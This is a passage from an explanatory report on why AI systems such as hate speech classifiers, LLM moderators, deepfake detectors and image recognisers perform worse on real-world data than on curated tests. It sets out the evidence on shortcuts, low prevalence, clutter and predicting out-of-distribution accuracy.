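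Results can also vary widely among curated datasets. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 87.9% accurate on several datasets combined, but 75.7% accurate on one in which much of the hate was implicit. Testing a model on a second team's dataset can therefore reveal that it depends on the first team's labels or on explicit wording. But if both teams found their posts by keyword, the test won't show how the model performs when less than 1% of posts are hateful.

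### Facebook's two percentages

Platforms rarely publish the error rates of their own models, which may perform better than public models, but internal Facebook documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in October 2021 include some estimates. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of that report, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech on Facebook. He thought getting beyond 10–20% would be very hard in the short to medium term. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3–5%.

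Facebook's public figure was over 97%. This was its proactive detection rate, the share of the hate speech it removed that its systems had found before a user reported it. The engineers were estimating how much of all hate speech the systems removed. In an invented example with 1,000 equally viewed hateful posts, both figures can be true:

| | Found by software and removed | Reported by users and removed | Left online | Proactive rate | Share removed by software |
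|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many user reports | 40 | 60 | 900 | 40% | 4% |
| Few user reports | 40 | 1 | 959 | 98% | 4% |

The software does equally well in both rows. The proactive rate rises only because the platform acts on fewer reports, which leaves more hate online. Something like this may have happened at Facebook. The documents show that the company cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the software look more successful in the public statistics.

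Facebook replied within days. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge Facebook by how much hate speech users actually see. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views, down by almost half in three quarters. Rosen said Facebook removed posts automatically only when it was very confident they were hate speech, because otherwise it would delete posts by people describing or condemning hate. It showed posts it was less sure about to fewer people.

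This is a reasonable defence, since a post that nobody sees does little harm. It also fits the engineers' estimate. If automatic removal prevented only 4% of hateful views, the share would have been about 0.052% without it, instead of 0.05%. Almost all of the fall must therefore have come from something else, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, which also depends on software. Rosen credited improved AI with a significant part of the fall but did not say how much came from each measure.

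Hate speech can make up a low share of views and still be seen many times. Facebook first published this share in 2020, at 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, calculated that this could mean 10 billion views a week, Fortune (2020) reported. The group also objected that an average hides how much more hate the algorithms show to some users than to others.

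### Large language models as moderators

A large language model can follow a written policy, so it might seem better able to separate an insult from an attack on a group. Scores on curated tests are fairly high. *PersonaHate* (2026), from November, compares tools on four benchmarks by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the large open models, scored 81%, and commercial moderation services scored 77–81%. On HateDay's random samples, no model exceeded 47% at any threshold.

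Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of a language model on a random sample. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and told it not to flag posts that were merely offensive. Much like the older models, GPT-5.1 achieved high sensitivity only with very low precision.

The prompt may explain part of GPT-5.1's poor precision. It counted attacks based on age, disability and disease as hate speech, but the annotators' definition did not list these groups, so the model could follow its instructions and still be scored as raising a false alarm. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but there appears to be no published test of them on a representative sample.

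Better instructions can help language models detect illegal hate speech. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) tested several models on Germany's law against incitement to hatred. When the models judged directly whether a post was illegal, their precision was 34–49%, partly because they treated offensive posts as illegal. In the other method, the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each part of the law, such as whether the post attacks a protected group and whether it could disturb the public peace, and a fixed set of rules combines the answers. This raised precision to 80–86%, with a sensitivity of 82–89%.

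Von Cossel works for the company behind this method, so an independent test would be more convincing. Precision would also be lower on any feed where illegal posts are rarer than in the test set. But the gain came from the same models applying the same law, which suggests some of the confusion between offensive and hateful posts is avoidable.

Pinterest already uses language models on live data to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. It draws a random sample of posts, with popular and suspicious ones more likely to be chosen, and a language model labels them. The system then reweights the results to represent all views. Staff check the model's labels against human labels, and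 the model costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

Even in this role, false alarms are the main difficulty. If 0.1% of views go to posts that break a rule, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. A platform that knows the error rates can correct the total:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

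With a sensitivity of 90%, the model's estimate of prevalence would be 0.19%, and the formula would correct it to 0.1%. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which posts the model flagged by mistake, so a moderator would still have to read a flagged post before deciding whether to delete it. Dobi and colleagues cover several of Pinterest's policies but publish no separate error rates for hate speech.

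## Deepfake detectors on material found online

Moderators must also judge whether the pictures and videos in posts are genuine. Most deepfake detectors look for traces of how a file was made, regardless of what it shows. These traces are often too faint to see, and ordinary sharing can erase them.

### What detectors look for

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of detector. Some detect the very fine patterns that AI generators leave in an image when they enlarge a coarse picture and remove noise from it. Some pass each frame through a large general-purpose vision model and sort the results into real and fake. Some measure how motion changes between frames. Others use a model that handles both images and text to look for visible mistakes, and many of these explain their answers in words.

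Researchers usually test detectors on datasets of fakes that they or other researchers made with known tools, along with real videos. The real videos mostly show one unobstructed face looking at the camera. Real and fake videos can also differ in frame rate or compression format, and a detector can use such differences as a shortcut for telling them apart. *FaceForensics++*, from 2019, has 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes, and many detectors score above 95% on datasets like it.

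Material that circulates online is much messier. Platforms compress each upload, which discards fine detail, and people crop clips, add captions and music, and repost them. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected political deepfakes from social media and found that they often showed several people or mixed real and synthetic elements. Nearly nine in ten of the images were only 480p or 720p. People who check such files rarely know which tool made them.

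### The 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook and its partners ran an early large test of deepfake detectors. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants trained detectors on about 115,000 videos of paid actors. Participants could check their progress on a public test set, but the organizers chose the winners by their results on a hidden set of 10,000 videos.

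The hidden set had the same proportion of fakes as the public one. It included clips from the internet and difficult material such as make-up tutorials. The organisers also altered some videos the way someone trying to fool a detector might, by adding face filters, inserting images or changing the frame rate.

The best model on the public set was 82.56% accurate. The winner on the hidden set, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%, and nobody reached 70%. The public leader therefore lost at least 12 points. (On its page for the dataset, Meta (2020) calls the 65.18% "average precision", so close comparisons with later accuracy figures are risky.)

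The top five on the hidden set had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public one, all within the top 2% of participants. Their hidden scores were almost identical, so the differences in their order mean little. Fortune China (2020) likewise reported that models with good public scores tended to do best on the hidden set. The public test was therefore useful for finding the better detectors, but it greatly overstated how accurate they would be. The challenge can't show why, because the hidden set changed the content, the alterations and some of the methods for making fakes all at once.

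### Files that people found suspicious in 2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on files that people had found online and suspected were fake. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists. Others were posts that X users had flagged. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

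Seven people labelled the files. They looked for original sources and fact-checks, and for signs such as mouth movements that didn't match the sound. They left out files they couldn't classify, duplicates, and any images or videos without a realistic face. The remaining files are probably harder to judge than a random sample of posts, because people submitted what they couldn't judge themselves. But leaving out the files the labellers couldn't classify removed some of the hardest cases.

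The table shows AUC. The first three columns are averages for three openly available research detectors of each type, and the last is for the best commercial detector.

| | Earlier academic sets | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning on part of it | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

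The research detectors did little better than guessing. The paper gives the fall in the video detectors' score as 50%, but its table implies 41%. The video detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

The commercial audio score is probably too high. When labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels partly depend on the kind of product being tested.

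Even the best commercial image detector could raise many false alarms in practice. It found 71% of the fakes with a precision of 99%, but 61% of the images tested were fake. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so if one image in a thousand were fake, about 6% of the images it flagged would be fake. The best video detector had a false-alarm rate of about 21%, so its precision at the same prevalence would be about 0.4%.

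### Fine-tuning and the human comparison

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Chandra and colleagues used 60% of the collection for this and tested on the rest. The audio detectors recovered most of their loss, and the best video detector reached an AUC of 0.82. The image detectors barely improved. (The paper gives both 0.73 and 0.55 for one of them. The table above uses the lower figure, which fits the paper's other results.)

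Poor training data was therefore a large part of the problem for audio and video. But the fine-tuning and test files came from the same sites in the same year, so this internal test doesn't show how well the improved detectors would work on files from 2025.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate, above every commercial detector. They didn't test any analysts, but inferred the figure from a second check of a tenth of the files, in which labellers disagreed on 7–9%. Two people can make the same mistake, so agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The labellers could also look up where a file came from, which detectors given only the file could not do.

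People judging by eye do much worse. In Liu and colleagues' test, 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips and were right about 55% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students.

### Clutter or newer generators?

The errors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* suggest that detectors struggle with both unfamiliar generators and videos that mix real and fake faces. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Fine-tuning cut this gap to 5%, so the detectors had probably struggled because these fakes were unfamiliar. Accuracy was also 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and fine-tuning only halved that gap.

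Clutter mattered most in audio. Even after fine-tuning, audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. Fine-tuned image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with text over them, but only 5% of their errors involved such images, so the text explains little of their total loss of accuracy.

These comparisons can't show how much each cause contributes, because a captioned clip may also come from a newer tool. Later experiments changed one factor at a time.

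*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on fakes from seven recent generators in a clean setting, where every video shows one person speaking, with no captions. Nine detectors trained on *FaceForensics++* had an average AUC of 0.84 on a set of face swaps and similar fakes, but 0.56 on the new videos. Clutter can't explain that drop. The new fakes also differ in type, since the generators made the whole scene and not just the face.

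In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments or stickers to older test sets. Average accuracy fell by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the detector and its training data. One detector's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 54.0%.

Clutter alone can therefore severely reduce a detector's accuracy, though some of the added clutter covered more of the picture than a typical caption would. Adding the same clutter to the training data raised accuracy on real social media clips by only about 5%. Either the training didn't teach the detectors to cope with clutter, or much of their difficulty with real clips had another cause.

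Liu and colleagues compared the effects of new videos and repeated compression on the same detectors. They measured AUC on an academic dataset, on new videos before any compression, and on the same new videos after compressing them repeatedly, as social media platforms do.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Academic set | New videos | New videos after repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine detail | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
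| Skyra-RL | Visible mistakes | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | Motion between frames | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep coped well with new generators and content, but compression removed the detail it relies on and, with it, nearly all of its ability to detect fakes. Skyra-RL's performance fell more on the new videos than under compression. D3's performance did not fall, but it was never very good. The share of the loss that comes from clutter therefore depends on the evidence a detector uses, so a figure for one detector can't be applied to another. The losses from new videos and from compression also can't simply be added, because a detector already performing at chance can hardly get worse.

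Genuine footage can cause errors too. D3's false-alarm rate was 39 points higher on real videos with camera faults such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grain in low light. Skyra-RL's sensitivity was 13 points lower on fakes of war, crime, disasters and CCTV footage, perhaps because real footage of such events is also chaotic and low-quality.

### Are current detectors better?

The best commercial products have improved on images. Lin and colleagues tested detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents. The best commercial AUC was 0.96 for images and 0.78 for video, compared with about 0.75 and 0.74 for academic detectors.

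The general-purpose model GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.97 for images and 0.85 for video. Some of its success may have come from finding fact-checks online, which wouldn't help with a fake that nobody had investigated yet.

These scores are imprecise because only about 32 of the images and 32 of the videos were genuine. The imbalance also makes accuracy misleading, since a detector that labeled every file fake would have been right on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four commercial tools beat that on images, and none did on video.

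Miyachi and Uys (2026) report results for their own company's detector, BitMind, in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on the 2024 collection, slightly above the best commercial scores from 2024. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 58% of the fake images but only 24% of the fake videos. A detector with an AUC above 0.8 can therefore miss three-quarters of fakes at a false-alarm rate a platform might accept.

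Research detectors still do badly. None of the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested in November 2026 caught more than 15% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62 for image detectors on recent fakes. Neither result covers the leading commercial products, which may do better.

### A moving target

Results from a realistic test set can be correct at the time but predict later performance poorly if the mix of tools used to make fakes changes, even if the backgrounds, captions and compression stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes from an old tool and 30% of fakes from a new one. If the old tool makes 80% of the fakes in circulation and the new one makes the rest, the detector catches 78% overall. If those shares are reversed a year later, it catches 42%.

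People who make fakes can also change them on purpose, as the 2020 organisers expected. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* warns that they may deliberately degrade an image to exploit a detector's weaknesses. If the detector is public, they can test their fakes on it before posting them. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes, and each new version of a fake has an independent 10% chance of getting past it. Someone who keeps trying will need ten attempts on average. If everyone did this, the detector would catch none of the fakes they posted, although it would still score 90% on a test set.

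One response is to keep updating the test. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of more than 50,000 items, which Microsoft and its partners last updated in spring 2026. An updated set can cover the latest deepfake tools, but not unreleased ones.

Another approach is to keep updating the detector. BitMind runs a contest that rewards some participants for detecting fakes and others for making fakes that current detectors miss. On video that included clips from new generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, its November 2025 detector had an AUC of 0.864, and its April 2026 version reached 0.936. The later version had trained on other fakes from some of these generators, and its design may also have changed, so the gain can't be attributed to newer data alone.

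Miyachi and Uys also ran a test closer to a forecast. They froze the April version and tried it on fakes that contest participants made in June and July. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, and these rates changed little over three weeks. But the test contained no genuine files, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The fakes also came straight from the contest, before anyone had captioned them or reposted them on social media.

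## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, a system did worse in at least one setting than its tests or its general record suggested. The table gives one pair of results for each case.

| Case | Clean result | Cluttered result | Metric | Main cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar recognition of vehicles | 96.8% | 22.8% | Accuracy among 40 vehicles | Altered echoes and unfamiliar views | Strong for a large loss, but the clean score is probably too high |
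| Project Maven | 70% | 30% | "Success rate", undefined | Unfamiliar terrain and objects | Weak, with no published test reports |
| Pedestrian braking | About a third fewer crashes | No measurable reduction | Crashes compared with cars without it | Darkness | Moderate, with about 70 crashes on unlit roads |
| Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes overall | 24 entries into closed freeway lanes | None in common | Probably unusual combinations of hazards | Strong for the incidents, but their rate is unknown |
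| Diabetic eye disease | 97% | 91%, with over a fifth of images rejected | Sensitivity, for different grades of disease | Poor photographs and clinic routines | Strong for accuracy, moderate for rejections |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.931 | 0.815 | AUC | Hospital identity as a shortcut | Strong for the shortcut, but the outside test had 39 cases |
| Hate speech | 40% | 9.4% | Average precision | Low prevalence | Strong for one day on Twitter |
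| Deepfake video | 0.93 | 0.55 | AUC | New generators and altered files | Strong for research detectors; the best commercial one scored 0.79 |

These losses are in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. Where guessing has a fixed score, a fairer comparison is the share of its advantage over guessing that each system lost: 88% for deepfake video, 78% for radar and 27% for pneumonia. The Waymo row doesn't measure a loss, because a crash rate and a count of incidents have no common scale.

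### Six causes

Shortcuts are clearest in the chest X-ray models, which could predict pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital. Shortcuts played a smaller part in the radar results, where removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points.

A system can also fail when familiar things appear in a new combination. Shaya's radar network did very badly on ten vehicles that it had seen only at other angles. Waymo's closed-lane errors may be another case, since its cars had presumably encountered cones, trucks and merging traffic many times.

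Poor inputs explain much of the drop in performance of pedestrian braking systems, retinal photograph analysis and some deepfake detectors. The evidence is strongest for braking, because IIHS changed only the lighting between tests.

Hate speech is rarer in a real feed than in test sets, which explains most of the gap in precision between them. For the same reason, most of a deepfake detector's flags would be wrong wherever fakes are rare.

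Deliberate adaptation means changing the input to defeat the system, for example by putting radar camouflage over a vehicle. People who make deepfakes have a similar incentive, but no study described here measured how much of the detectors' loss of performance came from attempts to evade them and how much came from ordinary improvements in deepfake tools.

Workflow problems arise outside the model, such as the extra journeys for Thai patients whose photographs were rejected and Uber's decision to put only one operator in each test car.

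The evidence often can't separate these causes. Maven's move to the Philippines changed both the terrain and the objects, and the radar test changed both the location and the amount of clutter. Experiments on ordinary photographs come closer to changing one thing at a time.

### Animals, household objects and swapped backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, at ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region.

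The network misidentified 19% of animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. Pictures from both groups could include bushes, darkness and motion blur, so extra clutter probably doesn't explain the increase. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and the network had probably learned to rely on it. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping therefore roughly halved the gap between familiar and new locations. The remaining gap could come from changes in lighting, camera angle and the ground still visible around the animal.

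Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, varied the position of the object as well as the background. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the room, the viewpoint and the object's rotation chosen at random. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. On those 113, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures.

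Clutter was probably not the main cause, since the objects were usually central and unobstructed, and many backgrounds were fairly tidy. When Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst settings of each factor for one network, accuracy differed by about 20 points for the object's rotation and 15 each for the viewpoint and the room.

Other objects in the picture had some effect. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the named object and showed networks only the contents of the box. This recovered roughly 10 to 15 points of the published loss in accuracy. In one set of results, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. But cropping also makes an object larger in the network's input, so the gain doesn't come only from removing clutter.

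*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) changed only the background behind each object. The researchers sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. A dog might appear on the background of another dog picture or of a picture from a random class. Both versions contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the wrong kind of background.

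ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 96.2% accurate on the original pictures, 82.3% on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. About 14 points of the 20-point drop occurred even with the right kind of background, so only the remaining 6 can be attributed to the wrong kind. Across the ImageNet-trained networks, the wrong kind of background lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

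### How newer models score

The newer figures below come from *WildIng* (2026), *DINOv3* (2025) and Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*

| Change | Original experiment | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to new camera locations, cropped animals | 92% to 80% | 91.7% to 84.5% (WildCLIP) |
| ImageNet to ObjectNet | Loss of 40–45 points | 88.4% to 79.0% (DINOv3) |
| Related to unrelated background | Loss of 6–14 points | Loss of about 9–19 points (35 models) |

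WildCLIP, a model adapted to wildlife pictures, loses fewer points at new locations than the 2018 network did, but its error rate still almost doubles. Local training data can make a large difference. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that a model tuned on British wildlife scored 88.8% on pictures from outside its training data, while general wildlife models scored 56–59%.

Progress on ObjectNet has been much larger. ResNet-152, a strong network of 2016, recognised 29% of the objects in the shared classes, compared with 79% for DINOv3. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that another Meta model scored 88.2%, higher than its 85.4% on ImageNet. ImageNet has more classes to confuse, 1,000 in all, so the difference doesn't mean that odd angles make objects easier to recognise. The model scored 79.0% when tested on all 313 ObjectNet classes. Both Meta models were trained on enormous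 image collections, which probably contain many more unusual views of household objects than ImageNet does.

Reliance on backgrounds has been more persistent. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by how closely the new object was related to the original one. In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the two objects became less alike. It fell more than in 2020, but that doesn't show that models have become worse, because the newer test had hundreds of narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, and many of the 35 models are several years old.

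Bersch and colleagues also examined one model that divides a picture into small patches and combines them into an answer. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer was wrong. Giving the patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. Some background errors may therefore come from how a model combines evidence rather than from failing to detect the object.

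### More objects or stranger objects?

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, separated the number of extra objects from how unusual they are. For two kinds of object, *a* and *b*, they calculated

score = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

where *p* is the share of photographs that contain the object or pair. The score is 0 if the two appear together as often as chance predicts, and it ranges from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together). Suppose toasters appear in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2%, and both in 0.5%. Chance predicts 0.02%, so they appear together 25 times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.6.

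On real photographs, several kinds of models scored 5 to 11 points lower when an object appeared alongside things it is not usually seen with. Larger models lost fewer points, but all of them still lost some.

The researchers then generated realistic scenes in which they controlled the number of objects and which ones appeared together. A version of DINOv3 had an F1 score of about 92% on objects alone, 88.6% on objects with four usual companions, and 48.0% on objects with four unusual ones. Clutter therefore did little harm when the companions were usual. The scenes had at most six kinds of object, and the researchers tried to keep each fully visible, so the results don't show what happens in densely crowded scenes.

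Pasting random objects into the training pictures raised the model's score on generated scenes from 62.6% to 95.0% for objects that never appear together in the original training photographs. On real photographs, it narrowed the gap between usual and unusual object pairings only from 5.5 points to 4.1. A developer who tested the remedy only on generated scenes would have greatly overestimated its value.

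### Whether the new cases are harder for everyone

A lower score in a new setting may just mean that the new cases are harder. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of one set of visual puzzles and 80.6% of a set designed to differ from it. The model had no special training on either set, so the second may just be harder.

Testing people in both settings is a good way to check whether the cluttered one is harder for them too. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list the objects in 100 generated scenes with a single object and 100 with objects that never normally appear together. The strange scenes were hardly any harder for people, who named the main object 97.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% in the simple scenes. DINOv3 fell from 98.0% in the simple scenes to 67.0% in the strange ones.

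Barbu and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ObjectNet at around 95%, based on seven people who listed the objects in each picture. Borji points out that listing objects differs from naming one isolated object, and he also found some wrong labels and objects that were extremely hard to recognise. Even if a tenth of the pictures were impossible to classify correctly, they would account for only about 10 of the 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy that models lost.

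Beery and colleagues had no human score, but they reduced the effect of pictures in which the animal could not be identified. Camera traps often take several pictures in a row, and biologists use the clearer ones to identify an animal in the others. When they counted a sequence as correct if the network recognised the animal in any picture, the error rate still rose from 15% at familiar locations to 29% at new ones.

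The objection is stronger in some of the eight cases than in others. People also struggled to spot deepfakes by eye, often disagreed about which tweets were hateful, and graded older patients' retinal photographs less well. No published figure shows how well soldiers find tanks in snow, and the radar studies of new scenes didn't test people.

### Whether failures get more attention

Several of these systems are well known because something went wrong. The Tempe crash and Waymo's recalls led to official reports, whereas a car that passes a lane closure correctly leaves no public record. The eight cases can therefore show that large losses happen, and sometimes why, but not how common they are.

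Other systems continued to work well. Lincoln Laboratory's radar system had few false alarms in a town, pedestrian braking worked on lit roads, and at Thai clinics Google's eye software found more cases than specialists did. Breast cancer screening software has also performed well in working clinics. *DINOv3* reports that a detector built on its model scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on a set with the same classes in six unfamiliar kinds of image. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a camera-trap system that scored about 90% on unfamiliar data from three habitats, although it has no comparable score for familiar data.

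Selection can also hide failures, because developers can decline to publish bad results.

Studies that put many systems through the same test are less vulnerable to either bias. All 35 of Bersch and colleagues' models lost accuracy, as did all ten radar classifiers on new scenes. But researchers still tend to test changes they expect to cause trouble. Yu and colleagues reviewed a wider range of outside tests in medical imaging and found substantial losses in only about a quarter of the algorithms.

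Many of the systems that held up had a narrow task, like the Lincoln Laboratory system, or well-controlled inputs, like the Thai eye software. But good inputs weren't always enough, because the eight systems in London varied widely in sensitivity on the same carefully taken photographs.

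## Predicting the loss from test data and simulation

Before deploying a system, a developer may want to predict how much its performance will fall, which of several systems will do best, and what will make them fail. A test can predict one of these well and the others poorly. For example, the public test in the 2020 deepfake contest ranked detectors fairly well but overstated their accuracy, while HateCheck identified likely errors but did not estimate how often they would occur.

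### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, each on data like its training data and on data from a new setting. They plotted each model's accuracy in the new setting against its accuracy in the old one. For many pairs of settings, the points fell almost exactly on a line once the researchers had transformed both accuracies:

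probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(old accuracy) + b

The probit converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This conversion spreads out scores near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.8. The probit of 95% is about 1.64. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.84, which converts back to about 80%. The table repeats this calculation for other accuracies and values of *b*.

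| Old accuracy | New accuracy if b = −0.2 | If b = −0.8 | If b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 68% | 24% |
| 95% | 93% | 80% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 63% |

The model with the best old score also has the best new score in every column, so the old test is enough to rank the models. But the size of the loss depends heavily on *b*, which a developer can't work out from the old data. Finding *b* requires testing models on labelled cases from the new setting, which also measures the loss for those models directly. With 400 labelled cases, a developer can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 4 points without the line. The line is therefore most useful for forecasting how a later model will do in a setting where people have already tested earlier ones.

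Miller and colleagues used R² to measure how well a line fitted each change. R² is the share of the variation in the transformed new scores that the line accounts for.

| Change of setting | R² |
|---|---|
| New web photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet | 0.996 |
| Small photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| New camera-trap locations, networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.88 |
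| New camera-trap locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Small photographs with artificial noise | 0.44 |

In the settings with a good fit, changing a network's design, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The loss can still be large when the fit is good. Earlier researchers had found similar lines for ObjectNet, where networks lost 40 to 45 points.

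### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data for models that detect breast cancer in tissue slides. Models that were 95% accurate on slides like those in their training data scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and accuracy on the familiar slides did not indicate which models would stay accurate on the new ones. Shaya's two radar networks likewise tied at about 91% on the standard test but scored 22.8% and 16.8% on new scenes.

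A model with a better internal score sometimes has a worse external one. For example, a model that relies more on the blue trays under the cracked eggs will score higher in the laboratory and lower on the packing line. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* ("ID" and "OOD" mean in and out of distribution, or familiar and new data). They took ten networks trained on the tissue slides and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten rounds, producing 1,000 versions. Among versions of the same network, those with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent.

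The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten rounds. They argue that earlier studies missed it because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. A developer who always keeps the version with the best internal score could therefore discard the one that would do best in use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship.

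An overall line can also hide groups of cases in which models with higher internal accuracy tend to have lower external accuracy. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four hospital systems and the 71,433 test images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the four training systems and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. But in a subset of 55,000 test images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

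An invented example with 1,000 new images shows how both can be true.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 80% | 90% |
| 770 of the new images | 80% | 78% |
| The other 230 | 50% | 80% |
| All 1,000 new images | 73% | 78% |

Model B is better overall but slightly worse for about three-quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would make the correlation negative, so finding some was expected. The result is more convincing because it also held for models not used in the search, while random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Models that did better overall did worse on a recognisable group, patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. The researchers also found subsets with a negative correlation that covered about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of camera-trap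 pictures. However, the search needs correct labels for the new cases, so a developer who doesn't have them yet can't use it as a warning.

A developer who suspects a shortcut could collect examples that break it, such as cracked eggs on grey trays, and choose the model that does best on them, but a handful of examples is not enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that validation sets with few such examples greatly overestimated later test performance and sometimes led to worse settings being chosen. With only two examples, a model that guesses between two classes has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

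Tests in several different settings are a better guide. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared many predictors of accuracy in a new setting, and the strongest was accuracy on held-out data from other new settings. This suggests that the egg company would learn more about a fourth packing station by testing at the second and third than by testing again on its own photographs. Accuracy on data from the original setting was still worth improving, but it had a linear relationship with accuracy in the new setting only on some tasks.

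### Agreement between models

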